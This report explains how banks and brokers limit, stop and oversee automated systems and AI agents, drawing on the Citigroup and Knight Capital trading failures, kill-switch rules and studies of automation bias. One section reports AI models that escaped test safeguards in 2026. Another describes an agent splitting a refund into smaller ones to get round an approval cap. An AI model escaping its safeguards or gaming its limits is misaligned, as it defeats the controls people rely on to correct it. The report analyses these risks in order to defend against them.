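Stock markets faced this problem well before language models. By 2010, some American brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier without checking the orders, a practice traders called "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

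The SEC concluded that controls are inadequate unless they act before the trade, and its Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have such pre-trade controls. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the trading systems.

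The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own credit limit, just as the dispute agent can't edit the refund service. The broker can hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but the first broker remains responsible for them. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

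The rule applies to every order sent through the broker's market access, so an AI agent's orders have to pass the same checks as a person's. The SEC lets each broker set its own thresholds, requiring only that they be "appropriate". A firm can therefore have a full set of limits that are too high to be useful.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker, which was subject to British rules rather than the SEC's, wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the total value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order system created 349 orders worth $444 billion.

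The trader checked the basket's size, but the field that normally showed its value depended on a data feed that was down. The system used a price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. Reading them all would have meant scrolling through nearly 40 screens, but the trader could override them without scrolling. A final box showed the total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

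The system had two kinds of limit, which the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) calls hard and soft blocks. A trader could override a soft block but not a hard one. The pop-up listed both kinds together, and 65 of its 711 alerts were hard blocks. The hard blocks applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Citigroup's trading algorithm applied its own automatic controls after these blocks, and those controls suspended orders during the sale.

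| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop single orders that are too large | −58 | −$248 billion |
| Algorithm rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | −7 | −$7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during the sale | −242 | −$163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade | 42 | $25 billion |

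The algorithm was set to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which limited how much it could sell before someone noticed. The trader saw an unexpected position at 9:07 and cancelled the basket at 9:10, fourteen minutes after sending it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

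Hard blocks and automatic suspensions halted orders worth about $411 billion that morning, while the warnings halted none. One incident can't show how useful warnings are in general, because regulators rarely hear about mistakes that traders correct in time. But it does show that a warning is weak because it leaves the decision to the person who made the mistake, who still believes the order is right.

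The main gap was that London had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The FCA found that the same control in London would have cancelled the entire basket. A hard limit of 95% of each share's average daily trading volume would have done the same. The London firm already applied that limit to orders that took a different route to the market. Citigroup added both limits within two weeks and cut the maximum for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

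The old $2 billion limit on one order was 34 times the value of the basket the trader meant to sell. In theory, 349 orders just below that limit could have added up to nearly $700 billion. Even the $4 billion basket limit would let through a basket 69 times the intended size. A firm has to set a general limit high enough for its largest legitimate trade, so it also needs tighter limits that fit the task, such as a rule that a refund can't exceed the original payment.

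The approval step for the $620 camera is partly hard and partly soft, because the agent can't get past it but the analyst can click through it as easily as the trader did. The refund service therefore enforces some limits, such as the size of the original payment, even after she approves.

### Widening autonomy in stages

Nobody knows the right limits on the first day, so a firm can start with tight ones and relax them as evidence accumulates. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, a website that accompanies a research paper, sorts financial agents into four tiers: assistive, bounded workflow, high-impact governed and critical autonomous. Controls increase with the tier, and each agent needs a pack of evidence. The invented bank might proceed like this:

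| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Decide live disputes with no effect, while clerks decide the same cases | It agrees with careful human decisions as often as two clerks agree with each other |
| Recommend | Propose decisions that staff approve or reject | 600 proposed refunds under $50 without a mistake; testers fail to trick it into a forbidden action |
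| Pay small refunds | Refund up to $50 alone; staff decide everything else | Three months within its caps; few objections from merchants |
| Pay and refuse | Refund up to $500 and refuse clear cases | None; the bank keeps testing and may move it back |

If the bank finds no errors in a sample of 600 cases, it can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below 0.5%. To allow for one error, it needs about 950 cases. It should set the sample size in advance, because if it keeps drawing new samples, it will eventually get one without errors even if the true rate is higher than 0.5%.

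This plan allows the agent to pay refunds first and to refuse claims only later. A wrong $50 refund costs the bank a small, known amount, but the bank may never learn of a wrong refusal, which costs the customer money.

At 300 a day, 600 reviews take two days, but merchants' objections take weeks to arrive. The timetable should allow time for the slowest evidence to come in, even if this delays savings a manager has promised for this quarter.

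Good results at one stage are also weaker evidence about the next than they seem. Fraudsters gain little by tricking the agent while staff approve every refund, but they have a reason to try once it can pay without approval. The bank could at first let the agent pay only 5% of small refunds without approval and compare the losses with those on the 95% that staff still approve. Testers should attack the agent again before each new stage.

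Firms must also be able to reduce a system's autonomy. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) quotes Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors. He wants firms to reassess their controls whenever they update a model, change a prompt, connect a new tool or widen an agent's mandate, with the depth of the review depending on the risk. The bank might run only the nightly test after correcting a spelling in a letter template, but after switching to a new language model it might again limit the agent to making recommendations for a week.

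One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended trading in a share if its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. Staff raised this limit to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile. The FCA found that nobody reviewed the change until after the incident two years later. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders. A bank can avoid leaving a relaxed limit unreviewed by giving it an expiry date, after which the old value returns unless someone renews the exception.

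### What American banks changed in late 2026

In July 2026, experimental AI models escaped the safeguards around their tests and gained access to systems at several technology firms. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported in November that several large and mid-sized American banks had responded by restricting their own AI agents.

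Four of the agency's sources said that some banks now limit what internal agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two sources described narrower credentials and test environments isolated from daily operations, and said that banks were adding agents to their existing identity and access programmes. One source said that banks were limiting how long agents can keep working and blocking agents' access to passwords and records.

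The camera refund passed through these same controls, which are all familiar to security engineers. The report relies on unnamed sources, with some details coming from one person, and it doesn't establish how many banks have taken which measures. It does suggest that some banks had given agents more access than their work required, since it describes banks removing access.

Brokers are getting similar advice from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA had already suggested that agents may need restricted system access, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The practices suggested in FINRA's next report, in December 2026, include giving agents no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora,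 2026). A broker that followed this suggestion could use the dispute agent to prepare refunds but not to pay them.

### Agents that work for the customer

A bank can limit the credentials of its own agents, but customers may also give their passwords to their own agents. The bank then sees a valid login and can't easily tell whether the customer approved what the agent does next. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that banks were rushing to contain the risk. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked outside agents, according to Daly.

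On 19 November, Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), announced plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol, a name that echoes the "know your customer" checks banks make on new clients. Tan (2026) explains in *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* that it should help a bank establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding which transactions to allow. Until the protocol is in place, Chia advises people not to give personal agents their login details, a warning Goh (2026) also reports in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*.

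Suppose a customer uses an agent to dispute a payment at the invented bank. Under such a protocol, the agent might present a digitally signed statement that names the agent and the customer and allows the agent to file disputes until the end of the month. The bank checks the signature and issues a key that works only for filing disputes. If the agent then tries to change the customer's address, the bank refuses, although the customer's own password would have allowed the change.

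MAS has announced the protocol but not yet developed it, so these details are a guess at how it could work. Knowing who sent an agent doesn't show that it is competent. An agent with a valid mandate could still misread a bank statement and dispute 30 genuine payments, so the bank would need volume caps for outside agents as well.

### What tight limits cost

Every limit reduces the savings expected from the agent. If an analyst must approve each dispute over $500, and 300 disputes a day exceed that amount, approvals at five minutes each take 25 hours of staff time a day. If the bank lowers the trigger to $100 and 2,000 disputes exceed it, approvals take 167 hours a day, which requires about 24 people working seven-hour shifts. Customers with valid claims also have to wait for approval.

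Narrow access can make the agent less effective. An agent that has access to only one customer's records at a time can't detect that 40 people have disputed payments to the same fake shop. The bank can use a separate program that checks all disputes but gives the agent only a risk score for each merchant. This keeps the agent's access narrow, but the bank has to build and maintain another system.

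Limits can also fail when small permissions add up to a large one. Suppose the service holds a refund of $1,200 for approval, and the agent, told to close cases quickly, tries three refunds of $400 instead. It can do this without intending to cheat, because smaller requests go through. The rule against a second refund for the same dispute blocks this, unless the agent can open new disputes. The bank should therefore apply the $500 trigger to the total refunded on each payment.

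Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one customer service agent is allowed to update postal addresses, and another is allowed to send replacement cards to the address on file. Each permission is reasonable on its own, and a different manager approved each one. But a fraudster who misleads the first agent into changing a customer's address can get a working card from the second. Citigroup's testing had a similar weakness. The PRA found that the firm tested its trading systems one at a time and never tested how an order flowed through all of them.

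Dimitriadis recommends testing an agent's full path, including paths that nobody expects, but a bank can test only a few of them. An agent with ten tools can make three calls in 1,000 possible sequences, and 15 calls in a million billion. Forbidding dangerous combinations is more practical. For example, the bank could hold any replacement card for a week after a change of address, no matter which agent or employee made the change, unless the customer confirms the change through a phone number the bank already had.

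## Stopping a system and carrying on without it

Holding replacement cards for a week closes one gap between two agents' permissions, but nobody can foresee every gap. When a fault gets past all the limits, someone has to stop the system. The FSB uses "kill switch" for anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from autonomous to human operation.

At the invented bank, the head of disputes switched the agent off at noon on the day of the tracking fault. (All figures for this bank are illustrative.) She decided quickly, but carrying out the decision involved several systems, and customers' claims kept arriving afterwards.

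### A shutdown, step by step

The bank lets more people stop the agent than restart it. The head of disputes, her deputy and the risk manager can stop it, and so can monitoring software if refusals far exceed their normal rate. An unnecessary stop usually causes a few hours of delay, but stopping the agent too late can harm hundreds of customers. The bank should therefore not punish an employee who stops the agent on reasonable evidence and turns out to be wrong.

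"Off" can mean several things, depending on what the bank cuts:

| What the bank cuts | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Payment channel | Refunds | Refusal letters and requests for documents |
| Outgoing messages | Letters and emails to customers | Refunds |
| Credentials | The agent's access to records and tools | Refunds and letters already waiting in other systems |
| Language model | New decisions | Refunds and letters already waiting in other systems |
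| Pending tasks | Waiting refunds, letters and repeat attempts | Work on new claims |

Cutting the payment channel, the obvious choice, would have protected nobody that morning, because the agent was wrongly refusing refunds. A sensible order is to hold payments and letters, cancel the agent's keys, and then send new claims to staff. The logs should keep running, since investigators will need them. All these steps have to be carried out in systems the agent can't change, because telling the agent to stop is no more reliable than any other instruction in its prompt.

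The agent receives about seven claims a minute, so if each takes three minutes, about 20 will be half finished when the bank cancels the keys. Staff can restart most of them from the beginning. But the agent may have requested a $40 refund and lost access before it could record the reply. A clerk who relies on the agent's notes will think the customer is still waiting for her money, so he should check the ledger. If he requests the refund anyway, the refund service will reject it as a second refund for the same dispute. Letters have no similar check unless the bank builds one, so some customers may get two.

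The bank must also deal with what the agent did before the stop, because restoring an earlier version of the software (a rollback) affects only future decisions. To find past mistakes, the disputes team searches the traces for "label printed". It should also search the hours before 9:00, because the fault may have started before the measure crossed the threshold that triggered the alert.

If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the bank can fairly easily put it right by reopening the case, paying the refund, and covering any overdraft fee the customer incurred. A refund paid by mistake is harder to reverse, because the customer may have spent the money, and recovering $40 can cost more than $40. Some harm is permanent, such as when a customer has already closed her account in anger. Before launch, the bank could write down how it would reverse each action the agent can take, and require human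 approval for any action it can't reverse.

The head of disputes and a validator must both approve a restart. The validator runs the corrected agent on the 75 claims it got wrong, to see whether the correction works, and on the 200 old disputes from the nightly test, to see whether the correction has broken anything else. For the first day after the restart, the agent either makes recommendations for staff to approve or decides a small share of claims.

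The queue puts everyone under pressure to skip this. If the agent is off for four hours and nobody else works on the claims, about 1,670 will be waiting. Even at full autonomy, the cap of $13,000 an hour lets the agent pay refunds only 30% faster than normal, so clearing the queue would take about 13 hours. Raising the cap would clear it sooner, but it would weaken a limit when the bank has least reason to trust the agent.

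### Between full operation and full stop

A manager whose only choice is between everything and nothing will probably hesitate. The bank can give her some settings in between:

| Setting | What changes | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial pause | Staff decide one type of claim | The fault affects a known type | Other types may share the cause |
| Lower limits | The agent may refund $50 alone, not $500 | The agent is overpaying | It can still wrongly refuse claims |
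| Human approval | The agent proposes and staff decide | Nobody knows how far the fault extends | It takes many staff, who may approve too readily |
| Earlier version | The bank restores the previous prompt or model | The fault began with an update | The old version may have the same fault or another one |
| Simpler model | Fixed rules decide easy claims and staff decide the rest | The language model is at fault | The rules are cruder |

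Going back to an earlier version would not have helped with the tracking fault, because the delivery company had changed its records and the bank had changed nothing. Switching to the fixed rule that looks for the word "delivered" would have helped.

The FSB suggests setting triggers in advance for moving from one form of human oversight to another, based on performance measures or users' requests. Without triggers, a manager may keep choosing the mildest setting to avoid admitting that her project has failed. The bank could require her to move to a stricter setting if nobody has found the cause of the problem within 30 minutes. The agent makes about 200 decisions in that time.

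### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million through a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent them to the market as one or more smaller child orders. In July 2012 Knight was adding code to the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had activated Power Peg.

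A counter originally stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The eighth server still had Power Peg, and orders for the new programme would activate it.

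The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when one of Knight's internal systems began sending staff automated emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth received 212 parent orders and sent millions of child orders for them, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors got better or worse prices as a result.

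Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges. According to the SEC (2013), this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which had required brokers to have pre-trade limits since the previous year.

### What Knight's staff could see and what they could stop

Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's problem was mainly observability. For 89 minutes the firm had evidence of the fault in emails that nobody read. After the opening, one part of the order system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would probably have exposed the fault within seconds.

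Senior staff saw a large position building up as the market opened. It was in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their main monitoring tool sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also lagged and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

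The staff knew that something was badly wrong, but not what it was. That was enough to justify a stop, and from then on the main failure was one of controllability. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders, although some strategies in one of its trading groups did shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, and the SEC found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

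Instead, they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse because those servers also still had Power Peg, which further parent orders then activated. A rollback is safe only if the older version is safe under current conditions, and nobody had tested Power Peg for years.

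A firm doesn't need to understand a fault before it stops the system. The invented bank's analyst also diagnosed the fault first, and the system made 15 more wrong refusals in the half hour that took. That delay was tolerable, but at Knight half an hour was two-thirds of the time the disaster lasted. The faster a system can do harm, the stronger the case for disconnecting it before investigating.

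### The kill function in European trading rules

Since January 2018, European law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, on any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU.

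*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), says the rule lets a firm with several trading systems use a mix of switches and procedures instead of a single switch. But a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately. ESMA also wants the procedures to be gradual where appropriate, because withdrawing everything at once can disrupt the market.

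Under the companion rules, whose British version is in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), trading venues such as exchanges must also have policies on their members' kill functions, on suspending a member's access, and on cancelling orders and completed transactions. If a trading firm fails to stop its own algorithm, the venue may therefore be able to stop it.

RTS 6 does not apply to the dispute agent, but a bank could borrow most of its design. The bank should be able to stop all of the agent's work, or any part of it, such as claims about undelivered goods, with one decision. To stop one part, the bank has to know which agent is responsible for each pending refund, letter and task.

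The analogy is weaker for unfinished work. An unexecuted order is a standard item in a known place, and cancelling it leaves nothing half done. An agent's unfinished work may be spread across many tools, and the agent may have passed some of it to other agents. The trading switch also leaves completed trades in place, so cancelling Knight's open orders would not have removed the positions it had already built up.

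Trading firms and banks differ most in what they must do after stopping a system. A firm that trades only for itself can often stay out of the market for a day and lose only that day's profit. A bank must still answer every customer who disputes a payment, and the American deadline of ten business days keeps running. The bank therefore needs a way to do the work without the agent as well as a kill switch.

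### A survey about kill switches

The survey reported in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) did not find what the headline says, although it has become the standard evidence that banks can't stop their AI.

The figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), based on answers from 230 American banking professionals in April. Most held senior posts, and their banks ranged from less than $1 billion in assets to more than $50 billion. When asked "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?", about 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill-switch protocols, for a total of 72%. The others chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

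Respondents had to name their bank's weakest area, so even someone at a very well-prepared bank had to pick one. Equally, a bank might have no kill switch and still count under "regulatory reporting" because its reporting is worse. The survey also counted people, several of whom could work for the same bank. If people had chosen at random among the four answers, any two would have received about 50% between them. The 72% is therefore decent evidence that bankers feel less ready to stop and report an AI failure than to handle the other two tasks, but it is not an estimate of how many banks lack a kill switch.

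Wolters Kluwer (2026) made a stronger claim in its press release, stating that 34% of respondents said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", although the survey had not asked them that. The company sells compliance software and services to banks, so it benefits when they worry about their controls. This interest is a reason to check the wording of the survey question, though it doesn't make the answers false. A more useful survey would ask each bank when it last switched off an AI system in live use, and how many minutes later the system took its last action.

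Duffus and May (2026), who both work for the company, accurately report in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that respondents felt least prepared in these areas. Their stronger point is that the kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it.

### Ten thousand claims without the agent

Suppose a trained clerk needs three minutes to decide a disputed payment. The bank's 10,000 claims a day would then take 500 hours, which requires about 71 clerks working seven-hour shifts. Claims arrive at weekends too, so if each clerk works five days a week, the bank needs about 100 on its payroll, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Clerks who have not decided a dispute for a year would probably need more than three minutes for each claim.

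The bank probably no longer employs these people, because it bought the agent largely to replace them. If it has kept ten clerks on duty each day, they can decide 1,400 claims a day, so the queue grows by 8,600 a day. By the end of the third day, 25,800 claims are waiting, and a customer who files one then will wait about 18 days for the clerks to reach it, which is longer than ten business days.

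The bank can reduce the work by making cruder decisions. If 6,000 of the daily claims are for small amounts averaging $15, it could refund all of them without review. The agent normally grants about 60% of claims, so the bank would pay roughly $36,000 a day on claims the agent would have refused. The remaining 4,000 claims would need about 29 clerks. Fraudsters will exploit the policy if they hear about it, so the bank should keep the threshold secret and end the policy as soon as it can.

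The bank can also find more people. Staff in other departments could train on disputes for a few days a year, or an outside company could promise to supply clerks at short notice. The bank could also send a random 5% of claims to its own staff all year. That takes four clerks a day, keeps their skills current, and gives the bank a set of human decisions to compare with the agent's.

Keeping 100 clerks idle in case the agent fails would be absurd, but a bank that keeps none will find its managers arguing against every stop. Some of their arguments will be right, because an agent that wrongly refuses one customer in a hundred may do less harm than a queue of 100,000 people. The fallback, meaning the tested way of doing the work without the agent, therefore determines how bad a fault has to be before anyone uses the kill switch.

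### Resilience rules and drills

Rules on operational resilience address the same problem in terms of its effect on customers. British banks and insurers must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, the most disruption it can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to test their continuity plans for computer systems at least once a year. Both sets of rules apply whether or not the failed system uses AI.

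Once a bank decides how long an outage it must survive, it can work out how many staff it needs. With ten clerks on duty, a two-day outage leaves 17,200 claims waiting. When the agent is back, it can process claims 30% faster than they arrive, and with the clerks' help it clears the queue in about four days. A two-week outage leaves about 120,000 claims, which take nearly four more weeks to clear. Ten clerks are enough for a fault that engineers can fix over a weekend, but not for the sudden loss of a vendor.

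However, the British tolerances don't apply to card disputes if a bank doesn't class them as an important service. The bank might set a tolerance for card payments but none for disputes about them.

The FSB suggests including AI in scenario tests. In 2026 the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a British industry group, added AI scenarios to the library that firms use for planning. In one of them, an attacker uses AI to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts. A bank should also rehearse the more ordinary scenario in which its own agent makes mistakes without an attack.

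A discussion around a table can show that two managers each thought the other had the authority to stop the agent, but not whether the switch works. To test the switch, the invented bank could turn the agent off for an hour on a quiet morning, and another time at 3 a.m., when only the deputy is available. It would record the time between the order and the agent's last action in the ledger and the letter system, which is much more informative than the time at which a dashboard changed to "off". During the hour, clerks decide real claims, which also tests whether their passwords still work.

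Drills can themselves cause losses. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with test data. One trading desk mistakenly kept using that data to generate price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and restricted the system involved. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that problem and not considering more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system. The plan for a drill should therefore have someone confirm at the end that every live system is back on live data, and the review of any failure should cover other systems too.

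### When many firms stop at once

A fallback that works for one bank may fail if many banks need it on the same day. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in a language model that ten banks use to handle disputes, and all ten switch their agents off. Each bank has a contract with the same outside company to supply 70 clerks at short notice. The company must now supply 700, but it may have planned for only one bank at a time.

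Buying a different model solves only part of the problem, because banks with different models can still have to stop them at the same time if they rely on the same data. Every bank that reads the delivery company's records would receive its new tracking format on the same morning. Wolters Kluwer asked respondents which dependency brought the most systemic risk to their AI operations, again with only four answers to choose from. Of the respondents, 37% chose external data and 21% chose "model monoculture", the use of similar models across the industry.

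When many firms stop their trading systems at once, they can damage the market. During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, many firms' automated systems paused as prices fell sharply. Each pause was a reasonable precaution for the firm, but together the pauses left few buyers, and some shares briefly traded at a cent. This risk supports ESMA's preference for gradual procedures. A firm that halves the size of its orders protects itself less than one that withdraws completely, but others can still trade with it.

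No firm can solve this alone, because it doesn't know what the others will do. The FSB suggests that firms explore joint scenario tests and sector exercises with AI providers. If ten banks were all planning to call the same 70 clerks, they would at least discover the conflict by rehearsing a shutdown together.

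## Human review and how well it works

When the invented bank's agent is off, clerks decide every claim themselves. When it is on, they check its decisions instead, which can be harder. A reviewer has to pick out a few bad decisions among thousands of good ones, and leave the good ones alone. (All figures for this bank are illustrative.)

### From approving each decision to setting the limits

The FSB's June list of forms of human oversight includes kill switches and AI monitors. The other four differ mainly in when a person gets involved:

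| Form | What people do | The FSB's example | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve each decision before it takes effect | Approving a health insurance claim | An analyst approves refunds above $500 |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watch, and intervene when needed | A chatbot passes frustrated customers to staff | An analyst responds to alerts about refusals |
| Human-in-command | Set the system's autonomy and limits | Highly autonomous systems such as agents | The head of disputes sets the caps |
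| Contestability | Reconsider a decision when a customer objects | An appeal against a refused loan | A clerk looks again at a refused claim |

The FSB thinks human-in-the-loop review may suit decisions where accuracy matters more than speed. The number of decisions also matters. If staff spent three minutes on each of the 10,000 daily disputes, they would need 500 hours a day, as many as they would need without the agent. They could approve cases faster only by reading less of each one.

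Human-on-the-loop oversight needs far fewer people, but they have to be told when to step in. In the FSB's examples, the system alerts them when its confidence score is low or a customer sounds angry. Such alerts would not have helped with the tracking fault if the agent was confident that "label printed" meant "delivered". The bank caught the fault because separate software was counting refusals.

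A person in command deals with the system as a whole. The head of disputes decides whether the agent may refuse claims and how much it may pay out per hour, but she never sees the claim for the $40 headphones. The customer who made that claim needs another way to reach a person, so high-level command works best alongside a right of appeal.

A firm can use all of these forms for one system. According to DIGIT's summary of the FSB's final version, supervision should be proportionate to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each use. In its examiner framework, the OCC similarly suggests more direct human oversight where a failure would have worse consequences. The OCC prepared the framework itself with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it. This is about the easiest case for human approval, because there was only one document and the OCC did not need it within seconds.

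### What a reviewer needs

The FSB's "ability, authority, and incentive" is a good summary of what a reviewer needs, but ability requires the right information, enough time and the skill to use both.

The information given to reviewers has to include the raw records, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's note "parcel delivered" will reasonably approve the refusal.

The time available for each review is easy to measure. If a manager expects a clerk to review 400 disputes in a seven-hour shift, the clerk has 63 seconds for each. Deciding a dispute properly takes about three minutes, so the target almost guarantees that the clerk will skip the records.

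Skills fade without practice, and DIGIT reports that the FSB's final text lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI. A clerk who spends two years approving an agent's proposals may lose the ability to decide a difficult dispute from scratch, which she needs to do when the agent is wrong. She also has to learn to recognise a new kind of mistake. People who check a colleague's work often look for signs of haste, such as a badly written letter, but an agent's worst letter can be as fluent as its best. This is another reason the FSB was right to drop its comparison of agents with "synthetic employees".

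Reviewers who have the authority to reverse a decision should also be allowed to answer "I can't tell" and pass the case to a specialist. If they must either approve or reject, they will probably approve cases they don't understand.

A bank that pays reviewers for accuracy can end up rewarding careless review. If the agent is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be 98% accurate. A reviewer who finds most of the errors but also overturns a few correct decisions could easily score lower. The bank therefore has to measure separately how many errors each reviewer catches and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturn.

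The FSB also suggests that firms record who is responsible for oversight at each stage of a system's life, and train people for the stage they oversee.

### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Psychologists documented automation bias well before banks had language models. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor a simple flight simulation, giving some of them a computerised aid that pointed out events. When the aid did not flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

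Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but even experienced reviewers often follow them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80% of the images correctly, or slightly more. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

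People also adopt biases from AI recommendations. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they had a low opinion of the recommendations.

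*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the study closest to a bank's situation. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some of the 1,411 participants received recommendations from a discriminatory AI and others from one programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops to find out the reasons for the choices.

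Participants were just as likely to follow the unfair AI as the fair one, according to a summary by the centre's own policy team (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. In the interviews, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

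An earlier account of the project, EU Policy Lab (2024), reports that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so this is not quite automation bias. The two findings are compatible because people can follow good and bad advice equally often while rarely following either. The participants did not distinguish good advice from bad, and their own biases still affected the outcome. A bank that looked only at how often its reviewers disagreed with the AI would have concluded that they were independent, even though their review provided very little protection.

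These experiments are limited because most participants worked for a short session on invented cases, with no customer to face afterwards. Someone who reviews the same kind of dispute every day may do better because she knows the work, or worse because she is bored.

### When human judgement adds something

Some field evidence is more favourable. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomised experiment with lenders who used a machine-based credit model. They gave some lenders a slider to adjust the model's recommendation, and found that this discretion improved lending outcomes. A lender may know something that is missing from the model's data, such as that a borrower has just lost its largest customer.

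The broadest evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations looked more promising for creating content, though few of the experiments tested this.

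When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone outperformed people, adding people made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. People who are better at a task are apparently also better at judging when to trust the AI on it.

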